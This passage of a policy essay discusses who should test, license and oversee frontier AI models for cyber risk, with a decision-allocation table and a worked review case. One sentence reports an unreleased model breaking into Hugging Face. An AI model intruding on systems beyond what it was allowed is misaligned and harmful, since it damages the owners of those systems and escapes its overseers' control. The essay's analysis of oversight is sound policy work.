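Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test models for cyber risk among other dangers. In June, Amodei compared such testing to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft. The new plan goes further by also letting the government block training and internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Parekh (2026) calls this close to "a license to train" in *AI: Pacing 2.0*. This power would cover cases that release rules miss, such as the unreleased OpenAI model that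 broke into Hugging Face.

Amodei again wants officials to follow a defined process, but a process doesn't determine how much risk is unacceptable. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgements, because the science of risk assessment is too weak. He still supports giving the government this power, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

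David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leading companies get rules that suit them. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes the argument that large developers can afford the fixed costs of testing and auditing, but companies that build many small custom models could not.

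If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.04 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 40 per cent for one that takes in $50 million. But the smaller company wouldn't need an audit under the Obernolte–Trahan draft, because its revenue is below the $500 million threshold. For a company at the threshold, the cost would be 4 per cent of revenue. A revenue threshold therefore answers much of Sacks's objection.

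Sacks had a better case in October against a bill he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the Obernolte–Trahan draft. If computing costs halved every year, a training run that costs $40 million today would cost $5 million in three years. A fixed threshold would then cover companies it wasn't meant for.

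Exempting every small company has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates respond that small models can also be dangerous, especially if users can download and alter them. A law could partly address this by having the government pay for an initial screening test of cyber capability. Fifty runs at $50 each would cost $2,500 in computing, plus much more for staff. Only models that scored high on the test would need the expensive audit, whatever the developer's size.

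Some critics on the left share Sacks's suspicion of the companies but draw the opposite conclusion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is leading the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Amodei's stake in the outcome is a good reason to have somebody else write the thresholds, but it doesn't show that outside testing is a bad idea.

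### An allocation for cyber risk

The table combines the most useful parts of these arrangements, with the five tests of authority in mind. The regulator is a civilian commission whose members serve fixed terms. The testing centre is a separate public body, such as a larger CAISI. The review panel is independent of both, and its judges and technical experts have security clearance.

| Decision | Who proposes | Who decides | Who checks | Who hears appeals |
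|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much added harm to accept | Regulator, after hearing a citizens' panel and exposed sectors | Legislature | Legislature's audit office, using each year's losses | Courts, on legal grounds |
| Which estimate of harm and benefit to use | Developer and testing centre, separately | Regulator | Security practitioners and economists with no stake in the model | Review panel |
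| Which test score triggers a review | Testing centre | Regulator, every six months | Outside scientists | Review panel |
| Whether a model reaches that score | Developer, by submitting the model | Testing centre | A second tester that the regulator chooses | Review panel |
| Release condition above that score | Developer | Regulator | An auditor that the regulator chooses | Review panel |
| Which defenders get early access | Defenders, by applying | Developer, using criteria the regulator has approved | The same auditor, by sampling refusals | Review panel |
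| Emergency stop of up to seven days | Anyone with evidence | Regulator | Testing centre | Review panel |
| Keeping a model offline for longer | Regulator | Review panel | Testing centre | Courts |

Developers would still decide whether to release any model below the trigger score, so most releases would need no permission. For models above that score, developers would still propose the release condition, because they know the most about their own safeguards.

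The NSA would have to give the regulator its intelligence about attackers but would have no vote. That departs from the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where agencies that exploit software flaws help decide whether to disclose them to the vendors who could fix them. The legislature would set the limit on harm because voters can remove its members. It would let the regulator set the test score, since a score written into law would soon be out of date.

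The review panel would be the weakest part in practice. It would have to hear almost every appeal, and few people have both the technical knowledge and the independence to serve on it. Appeals from small defenders over access could overwhelm it, so junior reviewers would need to handle those first.

### A model just over the line

Suppose the legislature has limited the added harm from any one model to $1 billion a year, and a model must be reviewed if it breaks into a simulated network in at least 50 per cent of runs. A new model succeeds in 28 of 50 runs, or 56 per cent. It is also unusually good at repairing software.

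The first dispute would be over the score. With 50 runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 69 per cent, so the developer could argue that the model may be below the threshold. Reducing the margin of error to six percentage points would take about 270 runs, and the result might still be unclear. The law should therefore treat any score of 50 per cent or more as enough to start a review, and let vetted defenders use the model during the review.

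The regulator then compares the release conditions. These invented figures are its middle estimates for one year:

| Release condition | Added harm | Damage prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted users | $0.06 billion | $2.4 billion | $2.34 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | $0.6 billion | $4.5 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Public service without filters | $1.2 billion | $6 billion | $4.8 billion |
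| Downloadable weights | $2.4 billion | $7 billion | $4.6 billion |

If the rule in the Obernolte–Trahan draft covered all these harms, every option would pass. An unfiltered public service would bring the largest net benefit but exceed the $1 billion limit. The filtered service is the best option within the limit.

The decision could stall here if the experts disagree about the harm. Suppose their highest plausible estimate is three times the middle one. The filtered service would then add $1.8 billion of harm, and only vetted access would stay within the limit. If the legislature hasn't said which estimate to use, the regulator will have to guess what it wanted, and whoever loses will appeal. But if the regulator chooses vetted access to be cautious, each month of it gives up about $130 million of net benefit compared with the filtered service, on the middle estimates.

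Hospitals could appeal next. Suppose small hospitals would bear $400 million of the filtered service's harm but gain only $100 million from better software. They would be $300 million worse off, but the panel would have no reason to stop the release because it meets the overall limit. The regulator could make the developer pay them that amount. But if the developer expected only $200 million of profit, it would withhold the model, and society would lose far more than $300 million. Public money could cover the difference, but only the legislature can provide it, so the law would need to set up a compensation fund beforehand.

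Secret evidence could cause another delay. If the NSA told the panel that foreign hackers were waiting for this model, the developer couldn't see the evidence or answer it fully. The panel could appoint a lawyer with security clearance to argue the developer's side. It should also have a deadline, perhaps ten days, after which the regulator's decision would take effect.

Even if everyone met the deadlines, the review might take 40 days, more than a fifth of a six-month lead over downloadable rival models. A foreign developer could publish an equally capable model before the review ended, and the American regulator could not stop it. Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which the two countries could build on. Officials could use it to warn each other about an attack that was already spreading, but it would not give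 either government a say in the other country's model releases.

Once the rival model was available, the regulator would have to recalculate the harm within days and might need to relax the filters. The small hospitals would still need help with repairs, but the developer they could have asked to pay for them would no longer be the main source of the danger.
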